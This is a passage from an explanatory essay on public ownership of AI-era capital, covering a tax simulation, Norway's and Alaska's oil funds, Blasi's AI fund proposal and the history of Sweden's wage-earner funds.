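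They also see a use for public shares long before that. A state that relies on wage taxes loses revenue when AI displaces workers. AI shares would probably gain value at the same time, so a fund that holds them would act as insurance. But a fund that buys at market prices pays for the gains that investors already expect.

### A simulation of taxes and ownership

Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares several of these policies in a model of 2,000 people over 600 periods, in which machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63. An income tax that paid for a UBI left it at 0.58, because it taxed income and not accumulated wealth. A wealth tax reduced it to 0.15, and a progressive wealth tax to 0.17. A 1% tax was enough to bring it down to 0.19 and a 2% tax to 0.15, while higher rates mostly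 drove wealth offshore.

Wossnig concludes that a government's solvency depends on adequate taxes and not on who owns the capital. Both of Wossnig's versions of public ownership, state ownership and a citizens' fund, ended insolvent, with government net worth at about minus 420 times annual output per person. But in both, the state promised a UBI while taxing income at only 15%, so it kept borrowing and the interest compounded. Governments that taxed enough stayed solvent and gradually used their surpluses to build up a majority stake in the economy's capital.

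The wealth tax that did so well was partly a share levy, because owners paid some of it by transferring shares to the state. The government ended up with a fund worth five to seven times annual output per person. The transfers took place at book value and did not depress share prices, so Wossnig treats the size of the effect as an upper limit.

A bigger worry is that Wossnig sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.6, which makes them complements. This value accounts for nearly all the variation in the government's finances, so the results on solvency may not hold if AI makes capital a substitute for labour, as Trammell and Patel expect.

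Wossnig also models a country that imports its AI, where a wealth tax on residents doesn't reach the foreign owners. The assumed markup gives foreign AI companies a rent of about 13% of the country's output each year, which they use to buy local assets until they own 69% of its capital. A 15% tax on robot income raises 1.5% of output and hardly changes that share. A 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of output and limits foreign ownership to 51%. A 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, with the revenue paid out to residents, limits it to 40%. Competition from open models can also reduce foreign ownership, but it leaves the government nothing to tax.

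### Control

1. In a post-labour economy, people can no longer bargain by refusing to work.
2. People who live on cash payments depend on the decisions of whoever pays.
3. Owners can direct firms and choose who runs them.
4. Therefore people should own the machines as well as receive income from them.

Trammell and Ho put the main proposals in order of how much control each gives to citizens:

| Arrangement | What citizens can do |
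|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, except hope that owners keep giving |
| UBI | Vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms in their own country |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same, and act as shareholders through the state, wherever the firm operates |
| UBC | Vote their own shares and receive dividends without the state in between |
| UBC with shut-off rights | Direct, stop or even destroy particular machines |

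In the last arrangement, each citizen owns some physical equipment fitted with a device that can switch it off, so people could stop production as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure, and offer the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

They acknowledge that the order is not strict. If a public fund holds 10% of an AI company, the fund's managers can expect a meeting with the chief executive. If the government instead divides the same 10% among all Americans, each person has about one three-billionth of the votes. Citizens gain independence from the state but lose most of their influence on the company, unless they pool their votes again.

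Economists will also ask why the state should hand out shares when people could buy them with a cash income. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. People might save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership might protect everyone, because a few people who controlled most of the machines could dominate the rest. And a large fund can do things that small savers cannot, such as buying into private companies. The second reason is the one that bears on control. Awkwardly, it means that the law has to stop people from selling their shares if each person's shares help to protect everyone else.

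Trammell and Ho also think the second premise may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour employers do not value highly, above all the elderly, and wealthy taxpayers support the courts that make other wealthy people pay. It is much less certain that this would last once hardly anyone's labour was needed.

### Spreading property or holding it together

The choice between UBC and a public fund predates AI. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade considered four ways to respond if automation raised output but held down wages. The four, as openDemocracy lists them, are the trade union state, the welfare state, property-owning democracy and the socialist state. Unions could force up wages, at the risk of fewer jobs. A welfare state could tax the rich to support the poor, though this would weaken incentives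 somewhat. A property-owning democracy would spread private wealth widely, partly by taxing inheritance. A socialist state would own much of the capital and could pay everyone a dividend from it, while markets continued to set prices.

The American philosopher John Rawls came to think that only two of these models could satisfy his principles of justice: a property-owning democracy and a "liberal socialism" with public ownership and competitive markets. He thought capitalism with a generous welfare state could not, because even if nobody was poor, a small class would control the economy and much of political life. This is a version of the control argument. Rawls did not choose between the two systems, and thought the choice depended on a country's history and traditions.

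In Rawls's liberal socialism, workers would usually have a say in running their firms, but this would matter little if automation left firms with hardly any workers. Meade's socialist state does not have this problem, because its dividend goes to citizens.

Equal ownership is hard to maintain in a property-owning democracy. In Wossnig's model, long-run inequality depends mainly on how much investment returns differ between households. The Gini coefficient for wealth settles at 0.44 if the standard deviation of returns is 3 percentage points, and at 0.75 if it is 7 points. This suggests that the equalising effect of a single grant of shares would fade, and that the state would have to keep redistributing. *Property-Owning Democracy*, a history of the idea, concludes that egalitarians should hesitate to present it as a clear practical alternative to the welfare state or socialism. Ownership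 of a public fund stays equal because nobody can sell their part of it. But the fund gives whoever governs a great deal of power, and a bad government could do more harm with it than if the shares were spread among private owners.

### The libertarian objection

Libertarians reject the idea that a society should choose who holds its capital. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from others by consent, however unequal the result. He also argued that a state can keep property evenly spread only by repeatedly interfering with people's free choices. On this view, the public has no claim on an AI company's profits, because investors paid for the chips, engineers agreed to their salaries and customers chose to subscribe.

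One reply is that the companies' ownership is open to challenge, because they trained models on a great deal of work without asking. Nozick's theory calls for correcting unjust acquisitions, but it would compensate the writers and artists whose work was used, not the whole population. Another reply is that the objection gives no reason to prefer taxation to common ownership, since a libertarian who calls a share levy theft should say the same of a profits tax that takes as much money.

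Economists have a narrower version of the objection. In theory, a one-off levy on existing capital is very efficient, because the owners cannot undo their investment. Korinek and Lockwood set it aside as impractical, because it looks like expropriation and a government cannot credibly promise never to repeat it. Investors who expect another levy will build less, and announcing a levy in advance has the same effect. A government can avoid both problems by paying for its shares, but then it has to find the money.

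## Public funds in Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska both finance public funds with oil revenue. Norway invests its revenue in about 7,100 foreign companies and spends part of the returns on public services. Alaska saves a smaller part of its revenue and sends every eligible resident a yearly payment. Norway is already one of the AI industry's largest shareholders, though neither government set out to own AI companies.

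### From oil to shares

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) puts its value at 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. That is roughly $2.2 trillion, or about $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

Oil companies, some of them foreign, pump Norway's oil and gas. The state takes most of the profit through a 78% tax, direct stakes in many fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company of which it owns about two thirds. Since 2022 most of the tax has been a cash-flow tax of the kind described in the previous section. The state also pays its share of the costs in the fields where it has a direct stake.

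All of this money goes to the fund, and each year the government takes out enough to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending. In 2025 the oil money exceeded that gap by 327 billion kroner. But most of the fund's value now comes from investment returns. Returns since the 1990s had reached 15,210 billion kroner by June 2026, about two thirds of the fund's value, according to *The investments* (2026), a report by Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund.

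Norway's fund invests only abroad, because spending so much money at home would overheat a small economy. Its managers may depart only a little from a benchmark index set by the Ministry of Finance, which is 70% shares and 30% bonds and gives bigger companies proportionally more of the money. The Norwegian government's *Executive summary* of its 2026 white paper on the fund attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. Management cost 0.038% of assets in 2025. A country with money to invest could copy most of this without being good at choosing investments.

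### Norway's share of the AI industry

An index fund buys AI companies because they are large. On 30 June 2026, Norway's wealth fund held 1.28% of Nvidia, 1.24% of Apple, 1.17% of Alphabet, 1.27% of Microsoft and 1.7% of TSMC, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). The table adds other large holdings listed in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026), with values converted at about 9.9 kroner to the dollar.

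| Part of the supply chain | Holdings, in billions of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Nvidia 62, TSMC 34, Broadcom 24, Samsung 23, ASML 18, SK Hynix 18, Micron 16, AMD 12 | 207 |
| Cloud computing, models and devices | Apple 52, Alphabet 50, Microsoft 35, Amazon 32, Meta 17 | 186 |

These holdings come to about $390 billion, which is 17% of the fund and roughly $70,000 for each Norwegian. Samsung and Apple earn most of their money from things other than AI, so this total overstates the fund's stake in AI. Still, Norway makes none of these chips and none of the leading models, but it owns more than 1% of many of the companies that do, and it paid the market price for every share.

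Norway's fund may not invest in unlisted companies. The country's parliament has rejected requests to allow such investments because of their cost and the difficulty of judging their performance. Allowing them could have let the fund buy into fast-growing AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia. The fund therefore had no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI during the years they grew most, except indirectly. For example, its 1.17% stake in Alphabet gives it about 0.16% of Anthropic, worth about $1.7 billion at the offer price.

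Because Norway's fund copies a share index, it is under pressure to buy shares in large companies once they list. SpaceX, which makes rockets and also owns AI data centres, went public in June 2026. Beforehand, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said that the fund would probably have to buy some shares and could gain or lose on them, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen* reports. At the end of June the fund owned 0.05% of the company, worth $1.22 billion. The shares later fell sharply. Anthropic's listing in November will probably lead to a similar purchase.

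A fund that tracks an index is exposed to any bubble in it. Skjeseth (2026), in *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020*, quotes Tangen saying that chips drive the fund's value "on a scale not seen before", and that an index fund can do little about the concentration. The central bank governor, Bache (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, told parliament in May to be prepared for a substantial fall from which the fund might not recover quickly.

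### How much Norway spends

Norway's payout rule limits spending, over time, to the fund's expected real return, which the government puts at 3% a year (4% until 2017). In a normal year the government should take well under 3%, so that it can take more in a recession or after a market crash. In 2026 the fund pays for about 27% of the central government budget.

If a fund earns a real return $r$ and pays out a fraction $p$ of its value each year, its purchasing power changes by about $r-p$ a year, apart from new deposits. Norway's fund has earned 4.51% a year since 1998 after inflation and costs. A fund with that return and a 3% payout would grow by about 1.5% a year in real terms and double in about 46 years. With a 5% payout, which Alaska now uses and the 2026 Senate bill for an American AI fund proposes, it would slowly shrink. The gap between return and payout matters because shares may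 not do as well over the next 28 years as they did over the last 28.

Norway's fund pays no dividend to citizens. Paying out 3% of it each year would give each person about $12,000, which is useful but well short of a Norwegian wage, even though the fund is the richest of its kind in the world. Matching its $400,000 per person in the United States would take about $136 trillion, far more than all listed American companies are worth. A public fund could replace wages only if AI made its shares much more valuable, or if the fund owned a far larger part of the economy than Norway's does.

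### Who controls the fund

Norway's parliament passes the law that governs the fund and endorses the major choices, such as how much of it to invest in shares. The Ministry of Finance writes the fund's mandate. The central bank, Norges Bank, decides what to buy and how to vote without asking the ministry. The white paper says the fund is only a tool for long-term saving, and warns that foreign governments may mistake its decisions for Norwegian foreign policy.

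In the first half of 2026, Norway's fund voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings and held 2,058 meetings with companies. With a stake of 1 or 2%, it can embarrass a board but rarely outvote it, least of all at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders control the vote. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) complains that shareholders' rights are weakening around the world.

The fund can also sell its shares in a company. For years an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, either for what they made, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, or for how they behaved. Norges Bank made the final decision. In the summer of 2025 Norwegians learned that the fund held shares in Israeli companies with links to the war in Gaza, and it sold some of them. Ministers then worried that the same rules might force it to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet,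 which supply cloud services to Israel. In November 2025 the government suspended new exclusions and appointed a committee.

The committee reported on 15 October 2026. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), it proposed that Norges Bank should normally try to change a company's behaviour before excluding it, and that the Council on Ethics should assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. The committee would also let the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers based in allied nuclear states. Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) quotes a Green politician who called this last idea "completely crazy". The government has yet to make its own proposal.

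The dispute matters for AI because a broad fund gets its income from owning nearly everything, including companies whose conduct voters dislike. If it excluded the largest AI companies on principle, it would give up much of the income from AI, and if it kept them, it would have only a small share of the votes to oppose their conduct.

### Alaska's constitutional amendment

Oil companies found oil on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. The next year Alaska sold drilling leases there for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many residents thought the politicians had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved, by about two to one, a constitutional amendment that requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income into a permanent fund. The legislature can invest the principal but not spend it. Investment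 income goes into the general budget unless a law provides otherwise.

Governor Jay Hammond wanted each resident to have a personal stake in the fund, so that voters would defend it. The first dividend law paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. In 1982 the US Supreme Court struck it down for treating newcomers unequally, and Alaska instead paid $1,000 to every resident who qualified, children included. The legislature had also written a formula into law:

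$$D = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (I_1 + I_2 + I_3 + I_4 + I_5)}{N}$$

Here $D$ is the dividend, $I_1$ to $I_5$ are the fund's realised income in each of the last five years, and $N$ is the number of recipients. The exact formula also subtracts some small costs. Using five years of income smooths out market swings. If the fund earns $4 billion a year, the five-year total is $20 billion, and 21% of that is $4.2 billion. Half of the $4.2 billion, shared among about 630,000 people, is roughly $3,300 each.

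### The 2016 cut

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, and Alaska, which has no state income or sales tax, faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law guaranteed the full amount.

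The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the Alaska Permanent Fund's dividend every year like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it. Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving revenue in advance for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment creating the fund made an exception for money going into it, but not for the income paid out.

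A 2018 law then limited the yearly draw on the fund to 5.25% of its average value over five recent years, falling to 5% from 2021. It did not fix how to divide the draw between dividends and public services. The old formula is still on the books, but Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider it unaffordable and have abandoned it. They now argue about the amount each spring:

| Year | Larger amount under discussion | Amount settled on |
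|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,050, under the formula | $1,022 |
| 2021 | $2,350, proposed by the governor | about $1,100 |
| 2025 | about $1,400, in the House budget | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,500, in the House budget | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

Alaska's dividend has risen as well as fallen. It peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022, a year of high oil prices (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee* reports that the 2025 dividend was the lowest since payments began in 1982, after adjusting for inflation. The extra $200 in 2026 came from higher oil revenue during the war between the United States and Iran. The same budget gave schools an additional $144 million, about what it would have cost to raise everyone's dividend by $220.

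Schena puts the fund at $91 billion, about $120,000 per resident. A $1,000 dividend for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents uses less than a fifth of a 5% draw, and the rest pays for government. In 2024 the dividend took 25% of the draw, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). Hammond's plan partly succeeded. Voters defended the fund, and in a 1999 advisory vote 83% of them opposed using its earnings for government. The principal is intact, but the dividend has lost most of its value since the state began to need the money.

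Norway's 3% guideline is not legally binding, yet successive governments have largely kept to it. One likely reason is that Norway also has high taxes, so the fund only supplements the budget. Alaska relies on its fund and its oil for most of the money that legislators can freely spend, so a bad year for oil soon puts the dividend at risk. A post-labour country would be more like Alaska, because taxes on wages would bring in little and the government would want the fund's income as much as its citizens did.

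### What the dividend does to work and poverty

Critics of unconditional payments often expect them to make people stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Because every Alaskan qualifies for the dividend, Jones and Marinescu could not compare recipients with non-recipients in the state. Instead, they used national survey data up to 2014 to compare Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen because its employment had matched Alaska's before 1982.

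Alaska's dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. In line with this, employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the country.

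This is good evidence about a modest dividend in one state, but weaker evidence about a large one. The payments were a small part of most households' income, the comparison relied on few years of data before 1982, and the oil boom made Alaska's economy unusual in those years. The money also came largely from oil sales and investments elsewhere, so it added to spending in Alaska. A national dividend financed by taxing residents would take spending out of the same economy it added to. The question hardly matters in a fully automated economy, but it matters a great deal in the decades before, while a country still needs its workers.

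The evidence on poverty is more straightforward. In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey used census records to compare household incomes with and without the dividend. They estimated that it lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the official poverty line each year, around 2 to 3% of the population. Their method assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which is a fair approximation if Jones and Marinescu are right about employment. Berman later found that the dividend had a substantial but shrinking effect on rural Indigenous families.

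Because everyone gets the same dividend, a cut hurts the poor most. Losing $1,000 takes 10% of a $10,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. A tax proportional to income that raised the same money would have spared most of the people the dividend had lifted out of poverty.

### Oil is not AI

Norway and Alaska both created their funds from a resource that the state already controlled, so nobody had to give up shares. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, objects to treating Norway as a model for AI mainly because AI "is not a natural resource" and its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. An oil field stays where it is when the government takes a larger share, but investors and engineers may leave or do less.

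Oil under the North Sea was worth nothing until companies spent heavily to find it, drill in deep water and bring it ashore, and many of their wells were dry. Norway took most of the profit without driving these companies away, because it also bore most of the cost of failure. This suggests that companies will invest even when the state takes a high share of the profit, provided it also shares the risk. The same rate might not work for AI, because an oil company that wants Norwegian oil has to pay Norwegian tax, whereas an AI company can train its models in another country.

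The objection also applies only to how a fund gets its money, not to what it buys. Norway owns part of Nvidia and Microsoft, though it did not control either company. A country can also build a fund without oil revenue. Canada's public pension fund invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers, and manages more than C$700 billion. But a fund financed by wage contributions has to collect them while people still earn wages. A government without oil or savings has to tax, borrow, or make companies hand over shares, as Sweden tried to do with its wage-earner funds.

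### Copying Alaska for AI

Joseph Blasi, a scholar of employee ownership at Rutgers University, proposes to do several of these things at once. In an interview, ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, the plan consists of an AI permanent fund in each state and another for the whole country, which would buy shares in a broad range of AI companies and infrastructure. Their money would come from:

- state treasuries
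- tax-free state bonds
- a tax on the AI industry's use of the internet, electricity and land
- gifts from billionaires
- interest-free loans from the US Treasury or the Federal Reserve
- stock options worth 1% of each AI company's equity every year

Blasi says this is not nationalisation, because the funds would mostly borrow and buy, as rich investors do. The tax on electricity and land most resembles Alaska's royalties, since it charges for scarce resources that AI companies need. The options amount to a gradual levy on shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it pays only if the company's value rises, and existing shareholders bear the cost.

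Blasi's justification is that AI companies were first to enter the field and use public systems such as the internet and the electricity grid without paying for them. He compares them to the holders of huge colonial land grants, who did not end up owning the whole country. This version of the contribution argument overstates the case, because data centres pay for their electricity.

Borrowing also brings in less than it seems to. A fund that borrows $100 billion at 4% and earns 7% makes $3 billion a year, or about $9 for each American. Paying every American an annual dividend of $1,000, like Alaska's, would take about $11 trillion of such loans. Interest-free loans would cut that to about $5 trillion, but only by shifting the interest cost to the Treasury or the central bank. If AI shares then halved in value, the public would still owe the full amount. Borrowing to buy shares works well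 for people who can afford large losses, so a fund meant to protect workers from AI should probably rely on it less than Blasi's proposal does.

Blasi would also drop universal payment, the feature that made Alaska's dividend popular. Payments would go first to retirees and older workers whose jobs AI had affected, then to young children as a starting stake. An income test would exclude the top tenth of workers in each state, and recipients would have to do some weekly work for non-profit organisations. More people would become eligible over time. Targeting makes sense while the fund is small, because a few billion dollars could help 100,000 displaced workers but would be almost nothing if divided among 340 million people. But officials would find it hard to establish whose job AI had affected, and most voters would have less reason to defend the fund because they would receive no payment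 from it.

New Mexico instead uses its funds to support education and childcare. Its State Investment Council manages $67 billion and pays for more than a quarter of the state's school education and more than three quarters of early childhood education. Families of any income can get help with childcare. These services may be harder to reduce gradually than a dividend, because cutting them means closing classrooms, but a dividend gives parents money they can also spend on rent.

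### Would Washington leave a fund alone?

The Hoover essay argues that governing public wealth is harder than collecting it, citing the early history of Social Security, the American public pension system. The 1935 law called for a large reserve built from payroll taxes, and policymakers debated whether to invest it in private shares and bonds. Business groups objected, as did the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg, who feared that Washington would gain too much power over companies. Some supporters of Social Security shared his worry. Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds, and within four years it had largely abandoned the reserve and was paying pensions out of current taxes.

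Hoover concludes that a future Congress would face the same temptation to redirect an AI fund in a recession or a war. It recommends safeguards modelled on those of Canada's pension fund. An independent process chooses that fund's directors, the law separates its assets from the government's budget, and changing that law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

Hoover leaves out the American funds that have invested in shares for decades. Alaska's fund has kept its principal for half a century, through several oil crashes, because the state constitution forbids the legislature to spend it. The constitution didn't protect the income, so politicians took that instead. Congress could create a federal AI fund by ordinary law, but a later Congress could spend both the income and the principal the same way. A constitutional amendment would protect them better,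 but it needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

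## Sweden's wage-earner funds

In the 1970s, economists at LO, Sweden's largest trade union confederation, proposed a way to build public funds without the oil money that Norway later used to buy its shares. Large companies would issue new shares every year to funds run by the unions, until the funds owned most of Swedish industry. The Social Democratic Party, LO's ally, replaced this plan with a much weaker one, and the funds it created lasted less than a decade.

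### High profits from modest wages

From 1956, LO negotiated pay nationally with SAF, the employers' confederation. LO sought equal pay for equal work, regardless of what each employer could afford, a principle that its economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner had developed. Pay became more equal, and firms that had survived only by paying low wages had to become more productive or close.

Suppose a profitable car maker could pay 40 kronor an hour, a struggling mill could pay 30, and the national agreement sets 30 for both. The 10 kronor an hour that the car workers give up goes to the car maker's shareholders, not to the mill workers. *Employee Investment Funds* (Meidner, 1978) described these "excess profits" as a side effect that grew as the wage policy succeeded. Companies also paid for most of their expansion out of profits, so growth enriched their existing owners.

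*Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022), a dissertation based on the archives of LO and the party, links the funds to a miners' strike in December 1969. The strike began without the union's approval and set off a wave of others. In 1971 LO's congress asked for a study of excess profits, which Meidner led with help from Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond.

West German economists and unions had already discussed similar funds, often with individual shares that workers could sell after some years. Meidner later recalled that he and Hedborg decided against individual shares when their train stopped at Heidelberg and they saw an advertisement in which a beaming worker accepted a share certificate from a bank clerk. They wanted employees to own companies together, and workers who sold their shares would also give up the votes that came with them.

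### A fifth of profits, in shares

Under the plan that Meidner's group published in August 1975, every company above a threshold of 50 to 100 employees would issue the funds new voting shares each year worth 20% of its pre-tax profit. The money would stay in the company. The funds could never sell their shares, and their dividends would pay for workers' education, research and culture. Local unions would cast the votes on the first 20% of a company's shares. Funds for each industry, with boards chosen mostly by unions, would cast the rest.

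Suppose a company has equity (assets minus debts) of $E$ and earns a return $r$ on it. It issues new shares worth $0.2rE$, so for every share that existed before there are now $1+0.2r$. After $t$ years, the fraction still in private hands is

$$p_t = (1+0.2r)^{-t}$$

With a return of 10%, a company with 1,000 shares issues 20 more in the first year, and private owners keep 98% of it.

| Return on equity | Private share after 10 years | Private share after 20 years | Years until the funds hold half |
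|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 82% | about 70 |
| 10% | 82% | 67% | about 35 |
| 15% | 74% | 55% | about 23 |
| 20% | 68% | 46% | about 18 |

LO published very similar figures. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's $8 Trillion Question* cites a projection that employees would gain working control of Volvo in five years and a majority within twenty, which implies a return of about 18% a year.

Private owners would lose control, but they could still grow richer. If the company with 1,000 shares had equity of 1,000 kronor and reinvested its whole profit of 100 kronor, it would be worth 1,100 kronor after a year, and the private owners' shares would be worth 1,078. The plan worked much like a 20% tax on profits, except that the unions received the proceeds as voting shares.

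The formula assumes that the return stays constant, that the company issues shares at the value of its equity per share, that it sells no other new shares, and that the funds never sell theirs. Some of these assumptions fit today's AI companies badly. Stock markets value a fast-growing company at far more than its equity. If the funds had to accept shares at the market price, $r$ would be the profit divided by the market value. For a company worth 30 times its annual profit, $r$ would be about 3.3%, and the funds would need roughly a century to reach half ownership. Meidner avoided this problem by valuing shares according to the company's assets. But a company that makes a loss, as OpenAI does, would issue no shares to the funds under either rule.

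Selling shares to outsiders slows the funds too. If a company also sells new shares worth a fraction $d$ of its equity to private investors each year, the funds' part approaches

$$\frac{0.2r}{0.2r+d}$$

and never gets past it. With a return of 10% and $d$ at 2%, the limit is exactly half, so the funds would never have a majority, however long they waited. With $d$ at 8%, about the fraction of itself that Anthropic sold to the public in November 2026, the limit is a fifth.

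### From majority ownership to buying on the market

LO consulted 18,000 members, and 95% of them preferred using the dividends collectively to paying them out to individuals. Its congress adopted the plan in June 1976, and OnLabor reports that the delegates then sang the Internationale. Three months later, the Social Democrats lost an election for the first time in 44 years. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* lists the funds among the reasons for the defeat.

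The party's leaders, above all Olof Palme and the future finance minister Kjell-Olof Feldt, liked the idea of a fund that would supply industry with capital, but they did not want employees to own a majority of industry. In February 1978 a joint working group from LO and the party proposed a compromise that exempted companies with fewer than 500 employees and let parliament reset the 20% rate every five years. The party's board rejected even this compromise in June. Palme told the board that the party had never decided to give wage earners a majority in the country's companies.

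Feldt then led a new committee, which reported in 1981. Companies would pay in cash, and only on profits above a normal level. The funds would use the cash to buy shares. This left existing owners in charge. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were listed on the stock exchange, and only 3 to 6% of listed shares changed hands each year.

At first, employers hardly worried. In a survey of about 400 business leaders in October 1975, two thirds expected the Social Democrats to tone the plan down. SAF, the employers' confederation, began its first campaign in April 1978 and campaigned much harder over time, even though the plan became milder. In 1982 it spent an estimated 60 million kronor, more than all the political parties together spent on that year's election, but the Social Democrats still won. On 4 October 1983, 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against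 the funds, many of them small-business owners who had come on buses, trains and flights that the organisers arranged.

Parliament passed the law that December by 164 votes to 158. During the final debate, a newspaper photographer caught Feldt, who was steering the law through parliament, writing a vulgar poem mocking the funds.

### What the funds owned

The law set up five regional funds, financed by a tax on profits and a small payroll tax. nordics.info puts the limit on their total capital at 17.5 billion kronor. Payments into the funds stopped after seven years. No fund could hold more than 8% of a company, so all five together could not reach a majority. The government appointed each fund's nine-member board, which included five union representatives.

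Ikebe reports that the funds accumulated about 15 billion kronor, less than 3% of the value of the Stockholm stock exchange in 1990. They typically had between 1 and 3% of the votes in a listed company, about as much as Norway's fund has in many large companies today. In 20 companies, the five funds and an older public pension fund together held more than 8% of the votes, but in each of these another owner held more.

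The funds' assets grew by about 15% a year between 1984 and 1991, mostly because of a booming stock market. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found in *Swedish wage-earner funds* that the funds generally met their financial targets but did little for wage solidarity or for workers' influence over companies. Werner, the leader of the Left Party Communists, complained in *Samhällsfonder inför 1990-talet* that little except the name remained of the original idea. On the right, Lindblad and Knutson, members of parliament from the western province of Värmland, wrote in *Avveckling av löntagarfonderna* that the funds had not brought the province a single job, although the local Social Democrats had promised in 1982 that they would solve its problems. Their account is partisan but plausible, because the funds mostly invested for the highest return.

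### Where the money went

The opposition had to decide what to do with the assets. Returning them to the companies looked impractical. A Liberal motion in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, pointed out that every company's tax returns since 1983 would have to be redone, that some companies had new owners or had gone bankrupt, and that employees had presumably accepted lower pay because the funds existed. Giving the assets to the pension system seemed risky. A 1985 article in the magazine Svensk Tidskrift warned that most pension funds could not hold shares and would have to sell them, pushing prices down, and that a later Social Democratic government could use the money to start new funds. In *Avveckling av löntagarfonderna*, the Conservative leader, Bildt, proposed irreversibly turning collective ownership into individual ownership.

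Bildt became prime minister after the 1991 election and dissolved the funds. According to Ikebe, about 6.5 billion kronor went to a new state pension fund that invests in small and medium-sized Swedish companies, and about 14 billion to foundations that pay for scientific research. The money therefore remained collectively owned, although Bildt had wanted individuals to own it.

### Why the plan failed

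Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) blames "terrified elites" for the failure of Meidner's plan. Ikebe disagrees because of the timing. The party's leaders had turned against majority ownership by 1977, before SAF started to campaign. SAF planned to spend only about 1.4 million kronor on the issue in 1978, a small fraction of what it spent in 1982. When employers attacked the milder plan much more fiercely, the same leaders went ahead with it. So they evidently dropped Meidner's plan because they didn't want it.

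This is convincing about the campaign but less convincing about the power of business. In January 1978 the party secretary, Sten Andersson, warned in a confidential memo that owners could cause a downturn by refusing to invest. Politicians who depend on private investment for jobs can give way without anyone threatening them. Meidner's group thought that tax and industrial policy could deal with an investment strike, but did not work out how.

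Among voters, opponents of union-run funds outnumbered supporters by 10 percentage points in 1976, 13 in 1979 and 39 in 1982. The sharp fall in net support after 1979 helps explain why the funds later had so few defenders, but not why the leadership abandoned majority ownership, because that decision came earlier. Another reason for the lack of defenders may be that nobody received any money from the funds. In 1981 the president of the metalworkers' union, Leif Blomberg, demanded a direct link between the funds and each worker's wallet. Alaskans, who get a yearly cheque from their state's fund, voted overwhelmingly to protect it. In Sweden, 75,000 people marched against the funds, and Ikebe found no organised mass demonstrations for Meidner's plan.

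Some critics objected to union control of the funds. The sociologist Walter Korpi, a Social Democrat, argued instead for "citizens' funds", with boards elected by all citizens. Meidner and Hedborg rejected this because they wanted the people who did the work to control it, and Feldt's committee thought citizens' funds too much like nationalisation. As late as 1981, an editorial in Svensk Tidskrift noted that LO and the party had not settled whether unions or politicians would run the funds. Korpi had a strong case, because a third of private-sector employees worked in firms with fewer than 50 staff, and pensioners had no place in the scheme. But the polls asked about union-run funds, so they cannot show whether citizens' funds would have been more popular.

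The timing was also unlucky. Late in life, Meidner thought that LO, the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the white-collar unions could have agreed on a fund in the autumn of 1978. A broad agreement might well have outlasted the law that eventually passed by six votes. Ikebe replies, though, that those partners wanted funds that supplied capital and would never have accepted a transfer of ownership. The original plan also needed 35 years at a 10% return, so with elections every three years it would have had to survive eleven or twelve of them.

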